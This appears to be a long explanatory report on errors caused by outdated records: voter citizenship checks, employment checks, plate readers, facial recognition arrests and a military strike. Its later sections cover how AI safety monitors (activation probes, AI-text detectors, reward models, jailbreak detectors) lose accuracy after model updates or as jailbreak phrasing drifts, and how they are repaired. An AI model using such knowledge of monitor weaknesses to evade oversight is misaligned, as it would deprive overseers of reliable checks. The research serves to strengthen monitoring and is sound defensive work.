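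Missouri searched SAVE for about 6,000 voters it already had some reason to doubt. It then told counties to temporarily bar the flagged voters before anyone had verified the results. In Boone County, the second person on the list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from the county clerk's staff. After DHS gained access to passport data, Boone County's list shrank from 74 people to 33, and St Louis County's from 691 to 133. Passport data is also incomplete, because it omits new citizens who never apply for a passport.

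In Arizona's Maricopa County, SAVE flagged 137 people, of whom 60 had voted. According to Declare, the county attorney's office investigated those 60 and found that 52 (87%) were citizens. That rate is far above the Bipartisan Policy Center's figure, partly because the investigators reached a conclusion about every person they examined. The rate may not apply to the 77 people who had never voted, because noncitizens whom a clerk registered by mistake have good reason to avoid voting and so could be more common in that group.

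*Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, from FactCheck.org, describes how Utah used SAVE as one step in a longer check. Driving-licence data confirmed the citizenship of nearly all of the state's two million voters but left 71,314 unclear. SAVE reduced that number to 8,836, and a staff review of other information reduced it to 486. By January 2026 the state had confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted. In a further audit that April, Utah found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones, according to Friedman and Orey.

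SAVE was useful in Utah because it cleared 88% of the doubtful cases. But if the state had suspended everyone SAVE could not clear, it would have suspended at least 8,350 citizens.

Some inflated counts have causes other than outdated records. In July 2026 DHS announced that it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Groves (2026) reported in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of them had applied to register but were still in "pending" status. DHS had counted applicants as voters, an error that better citizenship records wouldn't fix.

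None of these audits shows how many noncitizens SAVE wrongly clears.

### The officials' defence and the 2026 election

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, acknowledged to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that the system can't always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad. He argued that SAVE is a tool for states, and that states must decide what to do when it can't confirm someone's citizenship. A spokesperson for Texas's secretary of state called SAVE "the preeminent data source on citizenship", according to The Texas Tribune. Missouri's secretary of state said that no system is completely accurate.

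Broderick's argument is sound but incomplete. The Bipartisan Policy Center also concluded that SAVE is useful as a first screen but works poorly as the only check of citizenship. However, a first screen is harmless only if officials finish checking before they act, and Missouri barred voters before the checks were finished. DHS also acts on the flags itself. By March 2026, DHS had identified more than 25,000 potential noncitizens on state rolls and referred more than 20,000 names to its own investigators, according to The Washington Times.

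In a letter to California's attorney general, Senator Padilla's office (2026) relayed a whistleblower's allegations about later federal checks. USCIS allegedly told staff to investigate 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes each, and to accept data of doubtful origin as accurate. If the allegations are true, those checks would give little protection against an outdated record.

Swift and Huang (2025), in *The ‘SAVE’ Tool Could Disenfranchise U.S. Citizens*, called for testing before any state applied the new version of SAVE to its voter roll. A USCIS deputy said in June 2025 that his team had tested and deployed the update in two weeks. Broderick denies that the launch was reckless or untested.

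A list of flagged voters also goes out of date. In November 2025 USCIS wrote to five states to correct earlier results. Contreras (2026) reported in *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool* that Texas's secretary of state asked the agency in April 2026 to tell her office whenever it confirmed the citizenship of someone it had flagged. She had received no answer by mid-July. A county still using last year's list will keep pursuing people the federal government has already cleared.

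On 22 June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded federal voter eligibility database. The Supreme Court let states resume using it on 25 September (Swenson, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database*). By then the November election was so close that federal law allowed only checks of individual voters, not bulk uploads. Five weeks before the election, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found that the federal campaign had not produced large purges. States may now return to bulk searches.

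The Bipartisan Policy Center suggests that Congress adapt Help America Vote Verification, which the Social Security Administration has run since 2004, to check citizenship. Stella reports that the think tank considers it potentially more accurate than SAVE. To achieve that, the agency would need prompt notice of every naturalisation, because its outdated citizenship records cause many of SAVE's errors.

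### Name changes in employment checks

A person's citizenship record can be correct and still fail to match. E-Verify, another USCIS system, lets employers compare a new worker's details with Social Security and DHS records. A woman might marry and put her new surname on her driving licence but not tell the Social Security Administration. When her employer enters the new name, the system finds the old one and she receives a mismatch notice, the equivalent of a false non-match in biometrics.

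The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2010 that E-Verify had issued about 22,500 notices because of name mismatches in fiscal year 2009, and that about three-quarters of them went to citizens. Noncitizens were still overrepresented, since they received about a quarter of the notices but made up a much smaller share of the workforce. The figures also include misspellings and names entered in the wrong order, so they don't show how many notices resulted from a marriage or divorce.

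E-Verify has improved since its early years. The Washington Times reports a government figure of fewer than two workers wrongly flagged per 1,000 checked. The 22% for SAVE is a share of only the people flagged, so the two figures can't be compared.

The procedure for handling mismatches matters as much as the error rate. An employer may not dismiss a worker because of a mismatch notice while she is contesting it, so a worker with an outdated surname on file may have to spend time at a government office but should not lose her job. Flagged voters in Missouri had no such protection when the state told counties to bar them from voting before their cases were resolved.

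### Stolen cars and withdrawn warrants

Police plate readers photograph passing cars, convert each plate to text and check it against a list of wanted vehicles. When police recover a stolen car, somebody has to delete its entry, and every copy of the list has to be updated. Until then, a correct reading of its plate can lead officers to an innocent driver.

In November 2018, sheriff's deputies stopped Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner from Oakland, California, at gunpoint because a plate reader had matched his rental car to a list of stolen vehicles. Police had already recovered the car, but its plate was still on the list. The camera and software had worked correctly, so checking the plate again would only have confirmed the match.

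Two other stops had different causes:

- In 2009 a San Francisco plate reader mistook a 3 for a 7 on Denise Green's car in a dark, blurred picture. The list was correct, and officers could have avoided holding her at gunpoint by reading the plate themselves. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful.
- In 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, held Brittney Gilliam and four children at gunpoint because her plate had the same number as that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Nobody had checked the state or the type of vehicle. The city later agreed to pay $1.9 million.

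A better camera might have helped Green, and a simple comparison would have helped Gilliam. The deputies in Hofer's case would have had to ask the agency that reported the theft whether its entry was still valid.

Even when someone asks about a record, the first answer can be out of date. In *Herring v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009, an Alabama officer asked about warrants for Bennie Herring, and a clerk in a neighbouring county found one on her computer. She then looked for the paper copy and discovered that the court had recalled the warrant five months earlier. By the time she called back, officers had arrested Herring and found drugs and a gun.

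The court ruled five to four that prosecutors could use the evidence, because the record-keeping error was isolated negligence. The dissenting judges argued that excluding such evidence would give police a reason to keep their databases accurate.

Nobody has counted how many plate-reader alerts concern cars that police have already recovered.

### Two arrests in Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018, and held him for about 30 hours. A facial recognition search had compared a still from the shop's security video with a state database and returned his photograph, reportedly from an expired driving licence. Williams was not the thief, and prosecutors dropped the case.

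The age of the photograph is a weak explanation for this error, because Williams was not the man in the video and a newer photograph might have scored lower or higher. A search without a threshold would have ranked somebody first either way.

The video still was dim and grainy, and a cap shaded the thief's face, so the software had little facial detail to compare. The procedure after the search was a worse problem than the image. Police put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She compared images, much as the software had, but detectives treated her choice as independent confirmation. They arrested him without establishing where he was on the day of the theft.

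Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They must also review earlier cases in which they used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. These terms address procedure and officers' deference to the software, but don't set a maximum age for database photographs.

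An old photograph played a larger part in Porcha Woodruff's arrest. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for about 11 hours. A search of video from a petrol station had returned her 2015 booking photograph. Police put it in a line-up, although they reportedly had access to a newer licence photograph, and the victim picked her out.

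The newer picture would have given the victim a fairer comparison, but it might not have prevented the mistake. A face search selects people who resemble the suspect. When a line-up contains one such lookalike and several people chosen in other ways, a witness is more likely to pick the lookalike, however recent the photographs are.

The most useful information was Woodruff's pregnancy, which no photograph showed. An officer who met her at her door could see that she was pregnant, but the victim had not described a pregnant woman, and the woman in the video did not look pregnant. Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the software. A court dismissed the charges in March 2023, and Woodruff sued that August.

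### The school in Minab

A military target list is also stored reference data. It records what analysts believed about a building when they last examined it. If the building's use has since changed and nobody has updated the entry, a weapon can hit the intended coordinates and kill people who have nothing to do with the original target.

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes how Maven, the software company Palantir's targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

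Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if the intelligence was out of date, because software can process an obsolete entry as designed. Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's language model, Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

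The Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry by 26 November 2026. Without them, outsiders can't tell which of the possible causes was responsible. If no newer information about the site existed, the main fault was stale reference data. If a recent image was available and nobody looked at it, the procedure failed. If someone warned that the target was a school and officers trusted the system's output instead, the fault was their deference to the system. To settle this, the Pentagon would have to disclose when analysts last reviewed the site, what newer images they had, and who received any warnings before the strike.

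## Experiments on AI monitors after model updates

An activation probe can go out of date when developers retrain the model it monitors, just as a citizenship record can when the person naturalises. In tests on small open models, storing the weights with fewer bits rarely harmed a probe, but fine-tuning often did. The information the probe needed usually survived, so engineers could often repair the probe without labelling new examples.

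### How a fixed probe loses a signal that still exists

A linear probe gives each text the score

score = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. As Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out, the score depends only on movement along the direction of w. If an update moves a text's activations at right angles to w, the score doesn't change.

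Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and b is 0, so the score is the first activation. Activations for harmless texts are normally distributed around (0, 0) and those for harmful texts around (3, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless texts and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens if an update moves the activations while the probe and its threshold stay fixed.

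| Effect of the update | Centre of harmless texts | Centre of harmful texts | AUC | Harmful texts caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.98 | 75% | 1% |
| Harmful direction turns by 30° | (0, 0) | (2.6, 1.5) | 0.97 | 61% | 1% |
| Harmful direction turns by 60° | (0, 0) | (1.5, 2.6) | 0.86 | 20% | 1% |
| Harmful direction turns by 90° | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | 0.50 | 1% | 1% |
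| Both groups shift by 1 | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.98 | 95% | 9% |

After a 90° rotation, harmful and harmless texts are as far apart as before, but they differ only in the second activation, which the old probe ignores. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would restore the original AUC. If the update had instead moved both groups to the same point, no linear probe could tell them apart. In this example, after a rotation by an angle θ, the separation along the old probe's direction is cos θ times the original, which is half at 60°.

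The 30° turn lowers the AUC by less than 0.02 but reduces the probe's detection rate by 14 percentage points. When both groups shift together, the AUC doesn't change, but false alarms rise ninefold.

### Frozen probes on two open models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have roughly 2 billion and 7 billion weights. There were four kinds of monitor:

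- Harmfulness probes flag harmful requests.
- Privacy probes flag texts that contain personal information.
- Refusal probes separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe.
- High-stakes probes separate serious situations from trivial ones, using artificial sentences built from templates.

Each monitor had up to 1,000 labelled examples. Duan trained five probes at each of six depths in each model, each on a slightly different subset of the examples. The probes then stayed fixed while the models went through up to twelve updates.

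Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Three used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their training data covered general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information. Another three merged the same matrices into the model's weights. The last used safety data with QLoRA, which trains the added matrices on top of a quantized model.

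The design had 2,880 cells, each a combination of one model, monitor, update, depth and training subset. Three kinds of quantized model were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization, all forms | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
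| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization methods try to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning deliberately changes it.

The number of cells makes the evidence look stronger than it is. LoRA and merged LoRA failed in almost exactly the same cells, so testing both adds little evidence beyond testing one. All 240 QLoRA cells come from one update to each of the two models. The published confidence interval for QLoRA, 47% to 60%, assumes these cells are independent, so it understates the uncertainty about the next model.

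The comparison between QLoRA and LoRA is also uneven, because the QLoRA training used only safety data, while the LoRA figure averages results from three kinds of data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusal data with each method. Ordinary probes lost an average of about 0.074 in AUC with QLoRA and 0.077 with LoRA, so QLoRA may be no worse than LoRA.

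### Which monitors failed

The next table pools all the updates. Detections here means the share of positive examples that a probe catches at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in detections | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% | 4% |
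| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% | 0% |

Quantization accounts for a third of these cells but only 16 of the 768 large drops. Fine-tuning alone therefore caused a large drop in 82% to 86% of privacy cells. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove personal information, which probably changed the activations those probes read. That can't explain all the drops, because even if every privacy cell under those two updates had a large drop, so did about three-quarters of the privacy cells under the other five.

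The high-stakes probes lost nearly 12 percentage points of their detections, although their AUC fell by only 0.014. The privacy probes lost fewer points at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only because a probe with an AUC of 0.85 already catches few examples at so strict a threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they lost 13.8 points, the most of the four. All the 1% figures are rough because each full-sized test set had only about 150 negative examples, so one or two of them determine the threshold.

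Refusal probes may not be stable in general. Bakker and Louizos used the same collection of prompts as the other study, and on Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies tested, ordinary probes lost an average of 0.05 to 0.08 in AUC after refusal training. Part of the difference between the studies may come from how they summarize their results, because a median over many updates hides a few bad layers that an average includes.

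Duan notes that two models are too few to establish a general rule and that the high-stakes monitor is artificial. Without that monitor, the rates of large drops are slightly higher, at 2.5% for quantization, 48% for LoRA and 59% for QLoRA. Both models are far smaller than commercial ones such as Gemini, on which Google already runs probes. The updates were also modest compared with a new model generation, which changes much more than a few small matrices.

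### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

Detection rates quoted at a 1% false-alarm rate apply only if somebody resets the threshold after each model update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures the effect of leaving the threshold unchanged. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, a probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUC fell by only 0.006. With a million harmless requests a day, that would be about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

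The false-alarm rate can also fall. It at least doubled in eight of nine main comparisons in the paper's first phase. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in one. Such a fall can be worse than a rise, because it may mean that harmful texts also now score below the threshold, and missed texts produce no complaints.

An operator can reset a probe's threshold without harmful examples, because the false-alarm rate depends only on how harmless texts score. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests this repair, with the probe's weights unchanged, after fine-tuning that weakened a model's safety. One experiment used 100 harmless prompts for calibration. An operator aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate would need many more, since 1% of 100 prompts is a single prompt.

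### Why some probes survive larger changes

Tsatsos found much less damage to probes after heavier retraining. The study trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models, then tested them on two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

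On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by the cosine rule. The angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probes ignore.

The thresholds were less stable. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

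Where a probe reads the model may explain part of the disagreement with Duan. A chat model's input is the user's request followed by a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen probes at the end of the request and at the last formatting token in 138 versions of eight chat models, each version fine-tuned on harmless data.

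At the end of the request, the probes' AUC was at least 0.998 in every version, even one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last formatting token, the probes still ranked requests well, with an AUC of at least 0.98, but the old threshold no longer suited their scores. In the 84 versions where fine-tuning had clearly weakened refusals, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

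The probes at the formatting token were also less sensitive to harmful requests that the fine-tuned models complied with than to those they refused, which makes these probes a poor backup for refusals. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the median score was 0.39 for the harmful requests the models complied with and 0.62 for those they refused.

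Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the request, without formatting. Moving a probe to the end of the request may therefore be a simple way to protect it, though not completely. Cao and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which made them easy to tell apart. On requests from other sources, probes at the end of the request kept a median of 84% of their separation where refusals had weakened. Nobody in these studies made this comparison with privacy probes.

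One simulation suggests that probes are much more fragile. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a model's activations, and a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50. They say the noise rotates the activation by about 1°, but their formula gives it a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions. The noise is therefore about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, times as long as the activation, which rotates it by about 31°.

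In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, retraining on reasoning examples moved activations by similar angles, on average 16° to 38°. The probes in the main study kept working after that kind of retraining. Unlike random noise, which pushes every text in a different direction, a real update tends to move similar texts together. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse after adding the same vector to every text. Adding the same vector should hardly affect the ranking, so the simulation may contain an error. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

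The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while its accuracy dropped to near chance. An operator who monitored only confidence could therefore miss the failure.

### Predicting failures and realigning activations

Retesting every probe after every update takes labelled data and time, so Duan trained a program to predict which probes would lose the most AUC. The program used only information available before anyone tests the updated model, including the type of update, the monitor, the depth, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original activations.

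Duan scored the program by rank correlation, which is 1 if the program orders the probes perfectly and 0 if its order is no better than random. For types of update missing from the training data, the program reached 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model missing from the training data, it reached 0.67 against 0.64, a smaller gain than the margin Duan had set in advance. The program is therefore least useful to a developer who has just adopted a new model. An engineer with time to check only 30% of the probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops with the program than with simpler methods. Duan recommends using it to decide what to test first, but not to skip tests.

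To repair a stale probe, Duan realigned the activations instead of changing the probe:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through the old model and the updated one, and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map, A, that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one.
3. Apply A to every new activation before giving it to the old probe.

In the two-dimensional example, the map for the 60° turn would rotate every point back by 60°, so (1.5, 2.6) would become (3, 0) again. No map could help if the update had erased the difference between the two groups.

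Duan tried the repair on 216 cells. It was not needed in 105 and worked in the other 111: 51 privacy, 27 harmfulness, 24 high-stakes and 9 refusal cells. Realignment with random rotations or mismatched texts made the probes worse, so the gain came from matching each text's old and new activations. In a separate check, retraining probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which is further evidence that the signal had moved rather than disappeared.

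A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The average results were much better than this lenient criterion required, with privacy probes returning to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

Duan also reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated after realignment. AUC can't reveal such a need, because ordinary recalibration doesn't change the ranking of scores, so an operator should still check the false-alarm rate after a repair. The method requires a working copy of the old model, or its stored activations for a set of texts.

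### Describing a text by its distances to anchors

Bakker and Louizos wanted a probe that could move between models without a new map for each one. They choose 300 to 600 example texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by how far its activations are from those of every anchor. The distance is the angle between the two lists of activations:

distance(x, a) = arccos((x · a) ÷ (|x| × |a|))

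Here x is the new text's activations, a is the anchor's, and |x| and |a| are their lengths. With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Engineers train the probe on these lists. To move the probe to a new model, they run the same anchors through that model and compute the angles there.

Suppose a text's activations point at 40° and two anchors point at 0° and 90°, so the text is 40° from one anchor and 50° from the other. If another model's activations are all rotated by 30°, the text points at 70° and the anchors at 30° and 120°, but the distances don't change. A probe trained on these distances would give the text the same score in both models.

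The main version of the method joins the activations from all of a model's layers into one long list before measuring angles, so layers don't have to be matched between models. The table shows AUCs for probes on the model they came from and on a different model. For the last column, the researchers chose which model's probe to move by testing the candidates on other labelled models.

| What the probe predicts | Same model | Moved from another model |
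| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe answers (BeaverTails prompts) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers (Toxic-chat prompts) | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| The correct option (MMLU, two choices) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| The correct option (TruthfulQA, two choices) | 0.891 | 0.731 |

Ordinary probes moved between two models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did no better than chance on the trivia questions. Anchored probes also worked between models of very different sizes. One trained on a Llama model with 1 billion weights reached an AUC of 0.948 on a Llama model with 70 billion, almost as high as the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model.

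Moving a probe the other way, from a larger model to a smaller one, gave results near chance. The maths probe failed on GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.52. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the signal was present, but the anchors did not let the old probe detect it. For unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts, the AUC was only 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B. Both figures are very uncertain because the newer models gave unsafe answers to at most 5% of prompts, or about ten or fewer in a test set of 200. Performance losses were also larger when measured at a fixed false-alarm rate than when measured by AUC.

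Bakker and Louizos also tested whether anchors protect a probe when its own model changes. They compared ordinary probes with anchored probes that used one layer or six layers together. The table shows the change in AUC after fine-tuning on 256 refusal examples.

| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Anchored, six layers | Anchored, one layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.068 |
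| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | −0.093 | −0.042 | −0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | −0.081 | −0.003 | −0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | −0.048 | −0.001 | −0.067 |

On the 7B model, anchoring a single layer made staleness worse, and the same happened with 512 training examples. Anchoring six layers together nearly eliminated the loss. The researchers attribute the improvement to the anchored representation, but it may come mostly from combining layers. Their comparison lacks an ordinary probe trained on the same six layers at once, which a fair test would include.

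The 30° example doesn't explain this result either, because it requires running the anchors through the updated model, and the researchers kept the anchors' old activations. When they did run the anchors through the updated model, the loss for one layer on the 7B model with LoRA fell from 0.130 to 0.067. With six layers, new anchor activations made little difference in some cases and increased the loss in others. On the 3B model with 512 LoRA examples, for instance, it rose from 0.036 to 0.065.

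### Classifiers that read a model's output

A classifier that reads text instead of activations still runs after any model update, but it can fail if the new model writes differently. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested this with detectors of AI-written text. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained detectors on text from each company's earlier versions and tested them on text from the next version, using thresholds that flagged 1% of human-written abstracts.

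The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors. The failures came with particular releases rather than steadily over time, so retraining on a fixed schedule could easily miss them. Comparing a new model's vocabulary with its predecessors' would give early warning with little effort.

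Retraining on every version had drawbacks too. The researchers ran 23 detectors together, one for each version, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This wrongly flagged 12% of human-written abstracts, because false positives added up as they do in searches of a large face database. The rate would have been 21% if the detectors' errors had been independent, but they often flagged the same abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

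The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. It missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but only 6.5% of GPT-5's. Nakajima and Mizuno studied authorship detection, which depends heavily on style. A classifier for dangerous instructions may stay accurate for longer, because the dangerous content can stay the same when the style changes, but they didn't test this.

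### Reward models and the models they train

Developers use a reward model to score a language model's answers during training, which pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The reward model learns from the answers of an early version of the language model, and each training step then produces a slightly different version.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the resulting error into two parts. Let r be the reward model's score for an unfinished solution, q₁ the probability that the old language model completes it correctly, and q₂ the same probability for the new one. Then

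r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Suppose the reward model's score is 0.60, and the old language model would succeed 55% of the time and the new one 80%. The score's total error for the new model is −0.20, the sum of +0.05 from the reward model's inaccuracy and −0.25 from the change of language model. More data from the old language model could reduce only the 0.05. The change in success rate from 55% to 80% is a case of concept drift.

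*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which the reward kept rising during training while the share of tasks the language model completed peaked and then fell. A rising reward can therefore mislead developers. The reward model had too little training data and also learned from an outdated language model, so the change of language model may not explain the whole failure. The paper's method trains a new reward model for each new version of the language model.

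Other tests changed the model more abruptly. In *PRM-BAS* (2025), a reward model trained on solutions from Qwen2-VL was better at scoring that model's work than one trained on solutions from its successor, Qwen2.5-VL. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that training results dropped significantly when the reward model and the language model came from different base models. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model suits a given language model.

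Retraining the reward model can help even without new human judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the old judgements but weights each answer by how likely the current model is to give it compared with the original model, so an answer that has become twice as likely counts double. Doing this every few updates significantly improved summaries and chatbot replies, but it requires knowing how likely the original model was to give each answer. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model using unlabelled answers from the current model, and reports faster training and better results on new prompts.

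Reward models don't always go stale. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a reward model's probabilities stayed close to the true share of correct answers throughout training, across 25,600 answers per run. Its average probability never exceeded the language model's actual accuracy. The language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was small. The researchers also had an answer key, so they could check the reward model against current answers throughout the run. Such checks are much harder when people disagree about what a good answer is.

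## Tests of AI monitors as users and contexts change

A monitor can start to miss harmful requests even if the model it watches never changes, because people find new ways to phrase those requests. The best evidence of this over time comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. A detector trained on one month of jailbreaks missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

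### Ten months of jailbreaks

Chatbot companies don't publish their users' traffic, so Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled a substitute for February to December 2023 from three sources:

- A website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them supplied 76 distinct texts. The researchers recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws favoured the texts with the most votes, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest. This produced about 3,000 attempts.
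- An existing collection from online forums supplied about 900 more, after the researchers relabelled it and discarded most of it.
- WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, supplied 19,650 harmless prompts.

Most of the jailbreaks came without a harmful request, so the researchers added a different request to each of these. This prevented a detector from succeeding by memorising requests.

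The detector was a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned to label prompts. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the unchanged detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own labels, it missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels for every prompt gave the same result.

The dataset may understate the drift. Three-quarters of the attempts come from the 76 voted texts, so each of these texts appears about 40 times on average, and a popular one can keep reappearing for months. A detector that has learned one of them will probably recognise it again. The harmless prompts also came from a different source than nearly all the jailbreaks, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. The study is good evidence that a fixed detector gets worse, but the rate of decline on a real service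 could be quite different.

### Why self-labelling needs slow drift

Suppose harmless prompts score 0 and jailbreaks score 10, and the detector sets its threshold halfway, at 5. Each week the jailbreaks' score falls by 1. In the first week they score 9, so the detector labels them correctly and retrains, which moves its threshold to 4.5. By the sixth week they score 4. A detector that kept its threshold at 5 would miss them all, but the retrained one has a threshold of 2.5 and catches them.

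If the jailbreaks' score had instead dropped from 10 to 4 in a single week, the detector would have labelled every one of them harmless and then been retrained on those labels. Retraining only every six weeks would have the same effect, because the detector would have to handle six weeks of change at once. Self-updating face templates also fail when too much changes between updates.

Piet and colleagues found this limit by training the first detector on one week of data instead of a month. The table shows the share of jailbreaks this detector missed at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

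| Retraining | On its own labels | On human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Every month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every week | 2.7% | 0.2% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, weekly self-labelling missed 2.5%, slightly more than the 2.0% missed with no retraining. The researchers ran each variation only once, so small differences mean little.

They also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least certain about. With a full month of starting data, this raised the miss rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 2.2%. A detector is most likely to mislabel the examples it is least certain about, even though those examples look the most informative.

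### A detector that tests what a prompt does

The team's second detector ignores a prompt's wording and tests its effect on a model:

1. Check whether the chatbot's answer to the prompt was harmful, and stop if it wasn't.
2. Use a language model to separate the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. Replace that request with each of ten others that the test model normally refuses, and collect the answers.
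4. Flag the prompt if the answers contain at least five different types of harm.

A single harmful answer could be an ordinary mistake by the chatbot, but if the same text placed around different requests leads it to produce five kinds of harmful answer, that text is probably a jailbreak.

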